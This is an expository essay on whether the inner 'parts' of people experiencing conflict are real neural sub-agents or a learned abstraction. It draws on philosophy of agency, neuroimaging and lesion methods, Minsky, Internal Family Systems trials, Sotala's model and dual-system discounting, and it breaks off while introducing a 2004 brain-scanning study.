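# Inner Sub-Agents and the Brain: Neural Parts or a Learned Abstraction

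## What a sub-agent is, and what finding one in the brain would mean

People often describe inner conflict, the experience of wanting incompatible things at once, as a struggle between parts of themselves. A dieter offered a slice of chocolate cake may say that part of her wants to eat it and part of her wants to refuse. The remark is easy to understand, but it is much less clear what in her head, if anything, would make it true. Her brain might contain such parts, or a chooser above them. Or she might be applying to her own mind a concept of "agent" that she learned from other people's behaviour.

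Here, an *agent* is a system whose behaviour an observer can predict well by attributing goals and information to it, and which changes its behaviour when the consequences change. A *sub-agent* is a component of a person's mind that is itself an agent, and whose goal can conflict with those of other components. Psychotherapists use the word *part* for what a person experiences as a sub-agent, and using it doesn't require assuming that any sub-agent exists. A *module* is a component that is specialised for one function and partly independent of the rest, and damage can impair it selectively.

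Most other definitions of an agent are more demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes the standard conception in philosophy, on which an agent is a being that can act intentionally. On the usual theory, its desires, beliefs and intentions must also cause its movements in the right way. Elisabeth Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, warns that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler. If there are any sub-agents, they are presumably simpler than people, so a definition based on humans would nearly settle in advance whether sub-agents exist. The definition used here is closer to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that successful prediction is what justifies talk of goals and beliefs.

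Many philosophers would find this definition incomplete, because they want an agent to have the right internal states as well as behavior that can be predicted well from outside. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), for instance, identifies an agent's essential property as its ability to model what would happen if it acted otherwise. The clause about changed consequences partly meets this demand, because a system that adjusts when its actions stop working may have such a model.

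### Three claims that are easy to confuse

- The mind contains several agents.
- The brain contains one component that makes the person an agent.
- The brain contains a component that represents agents.

Someone could accept any one of these and reject the other two. Tissue that is active when the dieter works out what her mother wants need not want anything itself, just as tissue that responds to faces is not a face. If a scanner showed the same tissue active when she thinks about her own craving, that would suggest she was applying her *agent concept* (the mental representation she uses to recognise and predict agents) to herself. It would leave open whether the craving was an agent.

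The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a philosophical version of the claim about a single component. Suppose the dieter eats the cake and then disowns the craving, saying that it overpowered her and that she took no real part. David Velleman argues that because a person can disown almost any motive in this way, a theory of action needs a mental attitude that she cannot disown and that therefore *is*, functionally, the agent. He proposes the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Alfred Mele replies that a desire cannot be the agent because desires don't deliberate or decide, as agents do. For Mele, the agent is the human being who acts, and a dieter who gives in has taken part, though defectively. If he is right, it is a mistake to search for the piece of brain that makes her an agent, though some parts of the brain could still matter more than others for control.

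### Explaining the person and explaining the mechanism

"She refused the cake because she wanted to lose weight" is a *personal* explanation. It refers to the beliefs and desires of a whole person, and implies that she is answerable for what she did. A *subpersonal* explanation refers to the processes that produce the behaviour, such as the stages by which signals from the retina reach the visual cortex. "Part of me wants the cake" is awkward because it attributes a desire, as a personal explanation does, to something smaller than a person.

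In *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, Rupert rejects many philosophers' practice of taking facts about persons as given and leaving science to find the mechanisms beneath them. He reports finding no case in which working scientists turned down an otherwise better model of their data because it clashed with armchair claims about persons. He argues that science will find a self only if the best models of the data contain something self-like. One can adopt this method while doubting his stronger conclusion that there is no personal level at all. The dieter's remark is then data that a good model has to account for, whether with two sub-agents or with a single process and a habit of speech.

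### What form a neural realisation could take

The *neural realisation* of a mental function is the region, circuit or pattern of activity whose working constitutes that function. The simplest case is a region devoted to one job. Jerry Fodor's 1983 book on modules gave this idea its classic form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists his nine marks of a module: a restricted subject matter, mandatory operation, inaccessibility to consciousness, speed, encapsulation, shallow outputs, a fixed neural architecture, and characteristic patterns of breakdown and of development. To count as a module, a system needs most of these to an appreciable degree. Encapsulation, which matters most to Fodor, means that the system cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind. For example, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, the arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines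 make them look unequal, even after the viewer has measured them.

Fodor's modules make poor sub-agents. They run whenever the right stimulus arrives, whatever the person wants, whereas an agent is supposed to respond to the effects of its actions. Fodor confined modules to systems such as perception and language, and held that the systems for belief and practical reasoning, where one would expect the quarrel over the cake, are not modular. Later writers such as Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers extended modules to the whole mind by loosening the notion. *Modularity in cognition* defends this looser usage, in which a module is defined by its functional specialisation and need not have the features on Fodor's list. The definition of a module given above follows that usage, so a module can be an agent but need not be one.

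A realisation can also be a circuit spread over several places. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, describe a set of strongly interconnected frontal and temporal areas in the left hemisphere. These areas respond to language whether it is heard or seen, are selective for it, and are causally important for it. Language therefore has a realisation of its own, even though a search for a single language spot would fail.

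The hardest form to identify is a pattern of activity that recurs across tissue which also does other work. Researchers look for such patterns by decoding, which means training a statistical model to recover what a person saw or did from many points of the scan together. *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* describes an early study which proposed that the brain represents objects by widely distributed activity of this kind. A craving, or a resolution to resist it, might exist as such a pattern without having its own region, so failure to find a cake region counts against only one of the three forms of realisation. But if every mental difference depends on some difference in the brain, craving and restraint must differ in their patterns whether or not they are separate agents, so a decoder that tells them apart has not shown that there are two agents.

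### Five criteria

A claim to have found a realised sub-agent therefore needs tests beyond location. The table applies five such tests to two easy cases. One is the reflex that narrows the pupil in bright light, which works much like a thermostat. The other is the friend on the next chair, who hopes some cake will be left for her children.

| Criterion | The pupil reflex | The friend |
|---|---|---|
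| Its own goal | No. "Less light" describes what it does and adds nothing to the prediction | Yes. She wants to save some cake |
| Its own information | No. A light signal drives it, but it holds no record of the room | Yes. She knows things that the dieter does not |
| Flexibility when consequences change | No | Yes. If the children have already eaten, she takes a slice |
| Persistence over time | Yes | Yes |
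| Separability by damage or stimulation | Yes. Nerve damage can abolish it and spare the rest | Yes. She can fall asleep while the dieter stays awake |

Flexibility best distinguishes the friend from the pupil reflex. If a lamp brightened every time the pupil narrowed, the reflex would keep narrowing the pupil even though this let in more light. The friend would try something else if their efforts backfired in a similar way.

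The definition requires a sub-agent's goals to persist because a goal that an observer makes up anew for each action can't predict anything. Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that anyone who defines agency purely by behaviour has to require agents to be coherent, while a realist about mental representation does not. The definition used here relies on behaviour, so it accepts that requirement.

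The friend is an easy case partly because she has a body of her own. Inside one head, it is much harder to tell whether the whole person or a part of her is being flexible. The dieter passes all five tests as a whole person, so her clever adjustment to changed consequences is no evidence that a component of her adjusts that way. To count as a sub-agent, the component has to pass the tests by itself.

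### What scans, lesions and stimulation can show

In a typical functional MRI experiment the researcher sets a task and records changes in blood oxygenation, which track neural activity. The sound inference runs from the task to the activity. *Reverse inference* runs backwards: this area is active, it was active in earlier studies when people did X, so these people are doing X. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, points out that the argument is invalid as logic, and measures how much it is worth as evidence. With X for the mental process and Z for activity in the region, Bayes' theorem gives

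$$\frac{P(X\mid Z)}{P(\text{not }X\mid Z)}=\frac{P(X)}{P(\text{not }X)}\times\frac{P(Z\mid X)}{P(Z\mid \text{not }X)}$$

The last ratio, the Bayes factor, is large only if the region is active during X and seldom otherwise. Poldrack calculated it for Broca's area, the best-known language region, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5%). The Bayes factor is about 2.3, which by convention is weak evidence. A researcher who initially thought there was a 50% chance that language was involved should raise that to 69%, and one who started at 10% should raise it to about 20%. The factor was higher for smaller regions, at 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide and 1.7 for one 40 mm wide.

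Anyone who scans the dieter will probably be most tempted to point to the anterior cingulate cortex, whose activity many papers took as a sign of mental conflict. *When fixing problems kills personal development*, an fMRI study of conflict between "Real and Ideal selves", concedes that this reverse inference failed, because effort without any conflict activates the same area. It also argues that some reverse inferences are sound, and Poldrack too considers the method imperfect but not useless. But even a secure inference to conflict would not establish that there are sub-agents, since two tendencies to move the hand can conflict without either being an agent.

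In lesion and stimulation studies, the brain changes first and researchers then observe what happens to behaviour. In *Causal mapping of human brain function* (2022), Siddiqi, Kording and colleagues therefore rank well-designed studies of this kind as the strongest sources of causal evidence. The effects of stimulation can also be reversible. The extent of a lesion can be misjudged, however. *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions* (2025) recounts that when researchers re-examined the brains Paul Broca had described, the damage was larger and lay deeper towards the midline than he had reported. If damage to an area impairs restraint, then damage there is enough to impair it, but *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* notes that damage elsewhere may do the same.

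Neuropsychologists can infer more from lesions by comparing patients. In a *double dissociation*, one lesion impairs one function and spares another, and a different lesion does the opposite. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the textbook example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speaking and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves that such a result rules out a single resource driving both abilities, provided that more of the resource never makes either ability worse. Each patient does worse than the other at one of the abilities, so each would need to have less of the resource than the other, which is impossible.

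A double dissociation does not establish that there are two separate modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites work in which double dissociations arise in distributed networks with no separable components in the strong sense. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* gives an example. Distraction disrupts verbal and spatial memory in different ways, which psychologists had long taken as a sign of two separate stores. A model with no dedicated stores, in which the tasks differ mainly in the features that people encode, fit the data reasonably well, including the double dissociation.

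Lesion network mapping, a method for finding circuits, became the subject of a public dispute in 2026. It takes the site of each patient's damage, looks up its connections in a wiring map of healthy brains, and combines the results into a network for the symptom. According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, Martijn van den Heuvel and his colleagues found that the method yields nearly the same network for any condition, and essentially the same one for lesions placed at random. More than 200 studies had used it. Aaron Boes, one of the method's developers, answers that well-matched comparison groups can remove the shared pattern. According to The Transmitter's *Overdue debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, Shan Siddiqi, who led the review of causal mapping, once worried about the same similarity but became convinced that the results were real. Until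 the dispute is settled, a "self-control network" found by this method alone deserves little weight.

In the best possible result, one lesion would abolish the dieter's craving and spare her restraint, and another would abolish her restraint and spare her craving. That would be strong evidence that craving and restraint are separable. To show that the craving was a sub-agent, researchers would also have to change the consequences of eating the cake, for instance by making it taste foul, and show that the component itself adjusted.

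### The homunculus problem

An inner agent can also fail to explain anything. Suppose we say that the dieter refused the cake because a manager inside her weighed the options and decided against it. If the manager has wants, beliefs and a capacity to choose, just as she does, we still have to explain how it decided, and adding a second manager inside the first will not help. Philosophers call this little inner person a *homunculus*.

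The usual way to avoid an infinite regress of homunculi, proposed by the psychologist Fred Attneave and by Dennett, is to allow only inner figures that can do less than the whole. Each figure is then broken down into simpler ones until a simple mechanism can do each one's job. In *Reductionism ad absurdum*, Nizami denies that this works. He argues that a homunculus needs a brain to coordinate its capabilities, that brain needs a homunculus, and so on without end. His premise looks too strong for the simplest figures, since even a thermostat can compare the temperature with a set value without having a brain.

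Attneave and Dennett's condition limits what a useful sub-agent could be. One candidate is a component that pursues sweet food, responds only to what is within reach and how it tasted last time, and stops pursuing cake once it has made the dieter sick. This component would be far simpler than the dieter and might still meet the five criteria. An inner manager who understands calories, promises and the date of the dieter's sister's wedding would have nearly all of her own abilities, so saying that the manager refused the cake explains about as much as saying that the dieter did.

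## Inner parts in psychology and psychotherapy

Theories that divide the mind into parts are much older than neuroscience. Plato argued in the *Republic* that one thing cannot do opposite things at the same time, in the same respect and towards the same object, so a thirsty man who refuses to drink must have at least two things in him, one that pulls him towards the water and one that holds him back. The argument doesn't require either of them to be an agent. Plato settled on three parts, reason, spirit and appetite, and in the *Timaeus* he placed them in the head, chest and belly respectively. Freud also proposed three parts. The id presses for immediate satisfaction, the superego holds standards that the child takes over from its parents, and the ego has to satisfy both while coping with the outside world. Freud was more careful than Plato about location, and wrote that an earlier division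 of his had, for the time being, nothing to do with anatomy.

### Minsky's society of mind

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, wanted to explain how a mind could arise from things that have no mind. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described the mind as a collection of agents, each of which does something so simple that it needs no thought. His best-known example is a child building a tower of blocks, a task that no single agent can do alone. An agent called Builder only switches on other agents, which start the tower, add blocks to it and end the building. The agent that adds blocks switches on others that find a block, grasp it and put it on top.

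Minsky's agents also compete. Playing competes with eating and sleeping, and within play, building competes with knocking things down. Minsky proposed that the longer an agent's subordinates conflict, the weaker that agent becomes against its own rivals. A child who can't settle whether to build or knock things down soon loses interest in playing and goes to find something to eat, and no separate agent has to make that decision.

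Most of Minsky's agents aren't agents by the definition used here. They are closer to the pupil reflex, which is why his theory escapes the homunculus problem. In *The Self*, a draft chapter for a later book, Minsky (2005) describes something more like sub-agents: "sub-personalities", each with some control over its own goals and resources. A woman's Business Self prefers the profitable option, her Ethical Self the one that fits her ideals, and her Social Self whatever will please her friends. But these selves share most of her skills and common-sense knowledge, so they would do poorly on the criterion of having their own information.

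Minsky also ties inner parts closely to self-models, the descriptions people use of themselves in different settings. His character Joan regards herself as sociable among friends and anxious among strangers, and no single description would predict her well in both settings. He treats the idea of one central Self as another such model, useful partly because it stops people from asking how their minds work. His literal claim is that the mind consists of many simple processes, which he argued from everyday examples and engineering, not from experiments on people. Whether any of these processes add up to an inner person depends on which self-model Joan is using.

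### Internal Family Systems

Richard Schwartz, a family therapist, began treating clients with bulimia in 1981 and came to think that their inner lives worked like families, in which each member gets stuck in a role because of what the others are doing. His therapy, Internal Family Systems (IFS), distinguishes three kinds of part. *Exiles* hold painful memories, often from childhood, and the other parts keep them out of awareness. *Managers* try to arrange life so that nothing stirs up an exile. *Firefighters* act when a manager has failed and the pain is breaking through, using whatever stops it quickly, such as bingeing, drinking or hours of television. IFS also posits a *Self*, distinct from the parts, which is calm, curious and compassionate and which no trauma can damage.

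The theory would describe one bad afternoon for the dieter this way. When she was nine, her cousins laughed at her for taking a second helping at a party. The shame persists in an exile that still feels nine years old. A manager protects the exile by counting calories, avoiding buffets and criticising her body before anyone else can. At a friend's birthday, she takes a small slice of cake and her mother asks, "Are you sure?" The question triggers the exile's shame. A firefighter takes over, and she eats three more slices standing up in the kitchen, hardly tasting them. Eating relieves the shame for about ten minutes. Then the manager returns, harsher than before, and plans a week of fasting. IFS therapists call these two protectors polarised because the manager is terrified of losing control, while the firefighter doesn't care about control as long as the pain stops.

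The following week she tells her therapist about the binge. The therapist asks where she notices the urge now, and she finds a tightness in her throat. Ally, Veltz and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems*, call such a starting point a "trail head". The therapist then asks how she feels towards the urge, and she says she hates it. In IFS, that answer means that another part, probably the manager, has joined in, so the therapist asks whether that part would be willing to step back for a while. They repeat this until she says something like "I'm curious why it does that", which IFS takes as a sign of the Self. Therapists call this shift from seeing things through the urge to looking at it *unblending*.

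She can now ask the firefighter what it fears would happen if it stopped making her eat. It answers that she would be overwhelmed by shame. With its permission, she turns to the exile and revisits the party in her imagination. Ally and colleagues describe this phase, *unburdening*, as participant-controlled imaginal exposure to traumatic material. In the last steps, according to Wikipedia's *Internal Family Systems Model*, the exile leaves the old scene and releases its burden, which here might be the belief that she is disgusting. The firefighter can then give up its old job or take on a milder one.

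IFS writers differ in how literally they take parts and the Self. Schwartz has written that it is useful to think of parts as autonomous personalities or inner people, though he grants that this idea offends common sense and took him several years to accept. *Approaches to ketamine-assisted couple therapy*, a study in which he was a respondent, summarises the theory as holding that the mind is a "plural entity" and that everyone has an innate healing energy, the Self. Ally and colleagues describe parts much less literally, as "self-organizing patterns" that show up in emotions, thoughts and behaviour, and compare them to self-schemas, the organised beliefs that people hold about themselves. *When the clinician becomes the manager* leaves open whether the Self is real or simply a calm, non-defensive stance, because the clinical consequences matter more.

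These claims are very different, even if the dieter's session would go the same way whichever is true. A recurring pattern of shame and overeating requires only a memory and a habit. An inner person who is nine years old, holds beliefs and decides whom to trust would have to meet all five criteria. Like any homunculus, she would also need to be explained herself.

### Sotala's attempt to build parts from simple mechanisms

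Kaj Sotala (2019) tries to explain the exiles, managers and firefighters of IFS with mechanisms too simple to be people, in *Subagents, neural Turing machines, thought selection, and blindspots* and earlier essays in the same series. He had twice dismissed IFS as nonsense before he tried it and found that it helped him.

He starts with an imaginary robot that learns by trial and error. Some errors could destroy it, so it keeps a permanent store, the exile, of the situations that came just before past damage. A fear signal rises whenever the present resembles one of them. The danger is already close by then, so a second subsystem, the manager, learns which actions tend to lead to fear and blocks them early. A third subsystem, the firefighter, acts to get the robot out of the situation once the fear has begun.

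The subsystems influence behaviour by competing to place contents in consciousness, which the model treats as a workspace that holds one item at a time. Each subsystem votes for an item, such as a feeling of fear or an intention to cook breakfast, and a lottery picks the winner. If item $i$ has $v_i$ votes, its chance of being next is

$$P(i)=\frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j}$$

An intention becomes a movement only if it stays in the workspace for several steps in a row. A subsystem can therefore stall an action by interrupting often enough, even if its own intention never becomes a movement. Suppose a movement takes three consecutive wins and the draws are independent. An intention with 60% of the votes then becomes a movement after about nine draws on average, while one with 30% needs about 51. Sotala gives the robot's rational planner few votes, and he thinks much procrastination happens because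 the planner keeps proposing a task, such as doing a tax return, and other subsystems keep interrupting it.

The subsystems in the model also fail in ways that IFS therapists would recognise. Managers and firefighters respond to fear rather than to danger itself. A manager can keep fear down by preventing all thought about a topic, and a firefighter can do so with any sufficiently absorbing activity, such as eating cake in the dieter's case. A narrating subsystem has access to the intentions and actions but not to which subsystem produced them, so it reports that "I" did it. Sotala interprets the Self as the state of the whole system when no subsystem is overriding the rest, rather than as a further subsystem. This would explain why therapists reach it by asking parts to step back one at a time.

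Only some of these steps rest on neuroscience. Sotala took the store of dangers and the blocking subsystem from engineering papers on how to keep learning machines out of danger. The workspace comes from global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its specialised systems. Sotala's account of the competition draws on experiments about decisions. When people judge which way dots are drifting across a screen, neurons in a visual area called MT fire at rates that depend on the strength of motion in their preferred direction. A model in which evidence builds up to a threshold fits people's choices and response times well. Researchers also taught monkeys how strongly each of several symbols predicted the correct choice, and found neurons in the parietal lobe whose firing tracked the running total of the evidence. The neuroscientist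 Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues proposed that thoughts compete in a similar way. In their model, the contents of working memory add weight to rival if-then rules, and the first rule to reach its threshold takes effect and changes those contents.

The rest is Sotala's conjecture. He adds a second level of accumulation because Dehaene's race seems to restart with every new thought, whereas choosing a snack involves weighing several memories in turn. He identifies managers with learned rules that keep certain contents out of consciousness, and supports this with everyday stories, such as one about a boy on a camping trip who congratulates himself for no longer feeling upset when he has only stopped noticing that he is. He also suggests that different parts come with different bodily sensations because the brain uses the sensations to work out which subsystem to reward, an idea he calls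 "mostly pure speculation".

One of his conjectures explains her conflict over the cake well. If all the reasons for eating it came to mind first, they might push her past the threshold for deciding before she had considered any reasons against. So the reasons against interrupt early, and the reasons for then have to interrupt too, which she experiences as a tug-of-war. The conjecture would also explain why people find it easier to think once they have promised themselves not to decide until they have considered both sides.

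Readers of Sotala's essays objected that ordinary reinforcement might explain the same behavior. Eating relieves her shame within seconds and the harm comes days later, so the habit grows stronger even though she regrets it. There may be an expectation behind the habit ("if people see me eat, they will laugh"), but an expectation is only a prediction, with no desires to negotiate with. Sotala answers that his subsystems are simple learners, not miniature people, and he claims only that something like IFS *could* be true. His *Sequence introduction* moves further from the idea of inner people. It attributes apparent sub-agents to memory networks that are poorly integrated with the rest, and it treats the separation as a matter of degree, running from everyday procrastination through post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) to dissociative identity disorder. If he is right about that, she may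 have no definite number of parts.

### What the trials of the therapy found

Therapists have taken up IFS much faster than researchers have tested it. In *Internal Family Systems* (2024), Brownstone, Hunsicker and Greene reported that 45,764 therapists in the *Psychology Today* directory mentioned using it in April 2024. They could cite three studies that gave it some support.

Two of those three had a comparison group. Shadick, Augusto and colleagues (2013) tested the therapy on people with rheumatoid arthritis. Haddock and colleagues ran a pilot with depressed college women, which Matuschak summarises in *Internal family systems*. Joss, Comeau and colleagues (2026) later ran the most informative trial so far, reported in *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment*. They tested an online programme called PARTS on patients with PTSD.

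| Trial | Participants | Comparison group | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadick and colleagues | 79 arthritis patients, 39 of them in a nine-month IFS programme | 40 patients who received educational material by post | IFS did better. A year after treatment there were still benefits for joint pain, depressive symptoms and self-compassion |
| Haddock and colleagues, in Matuschak's summary | 37 women | Cognitive behavioural therapy | Depressive symptoms fell in both groups, with no significant difference in size or speed |
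| Joss and colleagues | 60 patients with PTSD, 30 of them in PARTS | A nature-based stress reduction programme for trauma survivors | PTSD symptoms fell in both groups, with no significant difference |

IFS did better than leaflets but no better than another therapy. People who spend nine months in a group get attention, company and a reason for hope that a leaflet doesn't provide, so the arthritis trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from working with parts and how much from being looked after. Schwartz also co-authored the trial.

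Joss and colleagues controlled for attention by giving both groups 16 weekly group sessions and eight individual ones. Patients in PARTS came to more of the group sessions and liked them better, which matters in a clinic where people drop out. But the two programmes didn't differ significantly on the primary endpoint, which the trial's registration, Cambridge Health Alliance's *The PARTS Study*, lists as the change in clinician-rated PTSD symptoms. The trial could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either programme, because with 30 patients in each group it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The IFS Institute's *New Research Milestone* reported that both groups had improved and that PARTS had better attendance and satisfaction, but left out the lack of a significant difference in symptoms. A foundation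 that the institute describes as its non-profit partner paid for the trial.

The most striking results come from studies with no comparison group. Hodgdon, Anderson and colleagues, including Schwartz, treated people with PTSD for 16 sessions, and only one of the 13 who finished still had the diagnosis afterwards. People tend to seek treatment when they are at their worst, and some would have improved anyway. Counting only those who finished probably also makes the result look better than it was. Ally, Tobiasz-Veltz and colleagues (2025), in *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention*, treated ten people who had both PTSD and a substance use disorder, and PTSD symptoms fell by 1.7 points a week. In the 2026 study of 30 PARTS patients, of whom 24 completed all the study procedures, PTSD symptoms fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Ally and colleagues say that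 without a control group they can't attribute the improvement to the therapy.

According to Wikipedia, a 2025 review by Buys found IFS promising, with strong qualitative and emerging quantitative evidence. Brownstone and colleagues think it is used far more widely than the evidence supports, and they worry most about clients with psychosis, whom the studies have excluded. Both judgements seem fair. IFS deserves larger trials, but nobody has yet shown that it works better than the alternatives.

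### From a helpful therapy to real parts

Improvement after IFS is weak evidence that people really have parts, although many who have benefited from the therapy draw that conclusion. The Bayes factor, which Poldrack applied to brain scans, can test this inference by comparing how likely improvement would be if people had parts and if they didn't. Patients in the nature-based programme also improved, by about as much as far as a small trial can tell, and their treatment wasn't designed around parts. So improvement must be fairly likely either way, which puts the factor close to 1. A defender of IFS could reply that the nature programme also healed people's parts, without naming them. That may be true, but then we would expect recovery after any decent therapy, and it would be even weaker evidence for Schwartz's theory in particular.

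Many other things could explain why patients improve. Most therapies offer a trustworthy listener, a plausible explanation of one's troubles and some hope of change. IFS adds revisiting painful memories in imagination and practice at noticing a feeling without being overwhelmed by it, but other treatments use both. In the 2026 study, patients whose compassion and detachment from their own thoughts increased more also tended to lose more of their PTSD symptoms (a partial correlation of −0.47). Ally and colleagues measured these changes with questionnaires that other researchers had developed for mindfulness treatments, and they couldn't establish which change came first. The dieter could also become kinder to herself without having separate inner parts. Wider research on psychotherapy doesn't settle what helps either. *Identifying functional mechanisms in psychotherapy*, a systematic scoping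 review, found no proposed mechanism of therapy with a description of what it actually does.

A better trial would keep the sessions the same and change only the vocabulary, so that one therapist asks what the bingeing part is afraid of and another asks what the client is afraid of when she binges. If the results matched, therapists wouldn't need to talk about parts. If clients did better with the parts vocabulary, it could still be only because imagining an urge as a character helps them think about it calmly. Outcome data can help therapists choose which vocabulary to use, but can't show whether the parts are real agents.

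Clients' reports, such as the dieter's that the firefighter answered her, are less direct evidence than they seem. A therapist who asks "what does that part want?" has already told the client that there is a part and that it wants something, and most people can produce an answer if they try. Sotala, who is sympathetic to IFS, suggests that unblending may work by sending a feeling through the visual imagination, so that a person sees, say, a talking fox and can respond to it as they would to another person. He writes that his own parts feel like bodily sensations and shards of desire, while an acquaintance had talking characters in her head before she had heard of the therapy. This variety suggests that at least some of the parts' personality comes from how people represent their conflicts, though the acquaintance's experience shows that it doesn't all come from therapists.

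Suggestion is an especially serious worry in IFS because the theory can accommodate almost any answer a client gives. In *The Rapid and Dubious Rise of the Internet's New Favorite Therapy*, the journalist McAllen (2025) describes telling Schwartz that she was sceptical. He asked her to focus on the scepticism, and the interview turned into a therapy session. If doubting the theory leads to more therapy, it is hard to see what a client could say that would count against the theory. Suggestion could also do harm. Brownstone and colleagues report that former clients have taken IFS practitioners to court over false memories, and they think that splitting the self into parts may have contributed. These lawsuits are allegations and don't prove that the therapy produced false memories, but an exile's memory of a party, or of abuse, needs the same independent checking as any other memory.

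Schwartz has a serious answer to all this, which is that his clients forced the theory on him. He had spent eight years as what he calls an "external-only" family therapist, in a tradition that discouraged any interest in clients' inner lives. He and his colleagues first explained bulimia by the client's position between her parents. When cases stopped fitting that explanation, he started listening to what clients told him about their parts, and several times they made him give up ideas that had become central to his theory. For the first few years he avoided reading other therapists who worked with inner figures, to avoid bias. When he did read them, he was astonished at how similar their observations were to his own.

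If his recollection is accurate, it counts against the crudest version of the charge, that he found parts because he was looking for them, but it doesn't rule out subtler influence. He came from a school which taught that people are basically competent and that the structure of the family holds them back, and he says IFS keeps this philosophy and extends it inwards. His clients and those of the other therapists he read also already spoke a language in which "part of me wants to" is an ordinary thing to say, which might be enough to explain the agreement between them. Today's clients have had far more exposure to the idea than his first ones. Brownstone and colleagues found that by 2024 about three million TikTok posts mentioned the therapy by name, so a client who reports a "firefighter" part in her first session may well have learned about firefighters online.

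## Whether the brain has separate impatient and patient valuation systems

The dieter's conflict over the cake is partly about time, because the pleasure would come at once and the benefits of refusing would come months later. Psychologists and economists usually study such conflicts with money because they can set the amounts and delays exactly. Some of them concluded that the brain has an impatient valuation system and a patient one. The predictions about these two candidate sub-agents are precise enough to test in a brain scanner, unlike those about an exile or a firefighter.

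### Preference reversal

Suppose the dieter chooses €10 now over €12 in two weeks, but prefers €12 in twelve weeks to €10 in ten. She will wait two weeks for an extra €2 if the wait starts ten weeks from now, but not if it starts today. Psychologists call this pattern *preference reversal*, and *What Do I Want and When Do I Want It* (Albrecht, Volz and colleagues, 2013) illustrates it with nearly the same example. If she could choose again after the ten weeks, she would presumably take the €10.

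Someone who discounted the future at a constant rate would never do this. In the standard economic formula, each week of delay multiplies the value of a payment by the same factor, δ. If δ is 0.99, €12 in two weeks is worth 0.99² × 12, or about €11.76, so she would wait. Moving both payments back by ten weeks multiplies both values by 0.99¹⁰, so it can't change which is larger.

People's discount rates fall as the delay grows. The economist Richard Thaler asked people how much they would want later in place of $15 now (described in Talmi and Pine, 2012, *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*). The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%.

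One way to fit such answers is a two-factor rule, which the economist David Laibson applied to individual choices. It keeps δ and adds a second factor, β, that reduces the value of every payment that isn't immediate:

$$V=\begin{cases}\text{amount} & \text{if paid now}\\ \beta\times\delta^{\text{weeks}}\times\text{amount} & \text{if paid later}\end{cases}$$

With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99, €12 in two weeks is worth 0.7 × 0.99² × 12, or €8.23, so the dieter takes the €10. When both payments are in the future, β reduces both and no longer favours the earlier one. The €10 is then worth €6.33 and the €12 €7.45.

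It is tempting to think of β as an impatient self and δ as a patient one. But a single *hyperbolic* rule, with only one parameter, produces the same reversal:

$$V=\frac{\text{amount}}{1+0.2\times\text{weeks}}$$

Here €12 in two weeks is worth 12/1.4, or €8.57, which is again less than the immediate €10. If both payments are delayed by another ten weeks, the €10 is worth 10/3, or €3.33, and the €12 is worth more, at 12/3.4, or €3.53.

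The table adds a fourth case, which averages the valuations of two valuers that each discount at a constant rate, one steeply (δ = 0.7) and one shallowly (δ = 0.99).

| Rule | €10 now | €12 in 2 weeks | €10 in 10 weeks | €12 in 12 weeks | Reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 10 | 11.76 | 9.04 | 10.64 | No |
| Two-factor | 10 | 8.23 | 6.33 | 7.45 | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | 10 | 8.57 | 3.33 | 3.53 | Yes |
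| Average of two constant rates | 10 | 8.82 | 4.66 | 5.40 | Yes |

So either one valuer or two could produce a preference reversal. Under the two-factor rule, the dieter switches to the €12 as soon as the earlier payment is no longer immediate, whereas under the hyperbolic rule she switches only when it is more than five weeks away. A careful experiment could tell the formulas apart, but a single valuer could follow either one, so the behaviour alone can't show that she has two selves.

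### The economists' two selves

Many economists have nonetheless explained these choices by inner conflict. *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity* (Glimcher, Kable and Louie, 2007) cites six such models, including Laibson's. In the earliest, Thaler and Hersh Shefrin described a far-sighted planner who tries to restrain a doer concerned only with the present. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine later proposed a long-run self that can influence a series of short-run selves, though exerting this control reduces utility.

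A model by George Loewenstein and his colleagues shows how little such selves may commit an economist to. A deliberative system gives an option the value $U$, and an affective system, which discounts delay differently, gives it the value $M$. The person acts on

$$V=U+h\times M$$

where $h$ is larger when willpower is weak or the person has a lot on her mind. Diederich (2023), in *A Dynamic Dual Process Model for Binary Choices*, objects that most formal models of this kind simply combine the two values, which makes it questionable whether they contain two systems at all. Her objection seems right as far as the choices go. If all that reaches behaviour is the sum, one valuer with a slightly more complicated formula would behave in the same way. The claim that there are two systems needs evidence from somewhere else, and the obvious place to look is the brain.

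### The evidence for two systems

In 2004 Samuel McClure, Laibson, Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen published what looked like that evidence. They scanned 14 people choosing between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later. The sums ranged from $5 to $40 and the dates from the same day to six weeks later, with at least two weeks between the two options. At the end the researchers paid out one choice picked at random, so people had a reason to choose what they really preferred.

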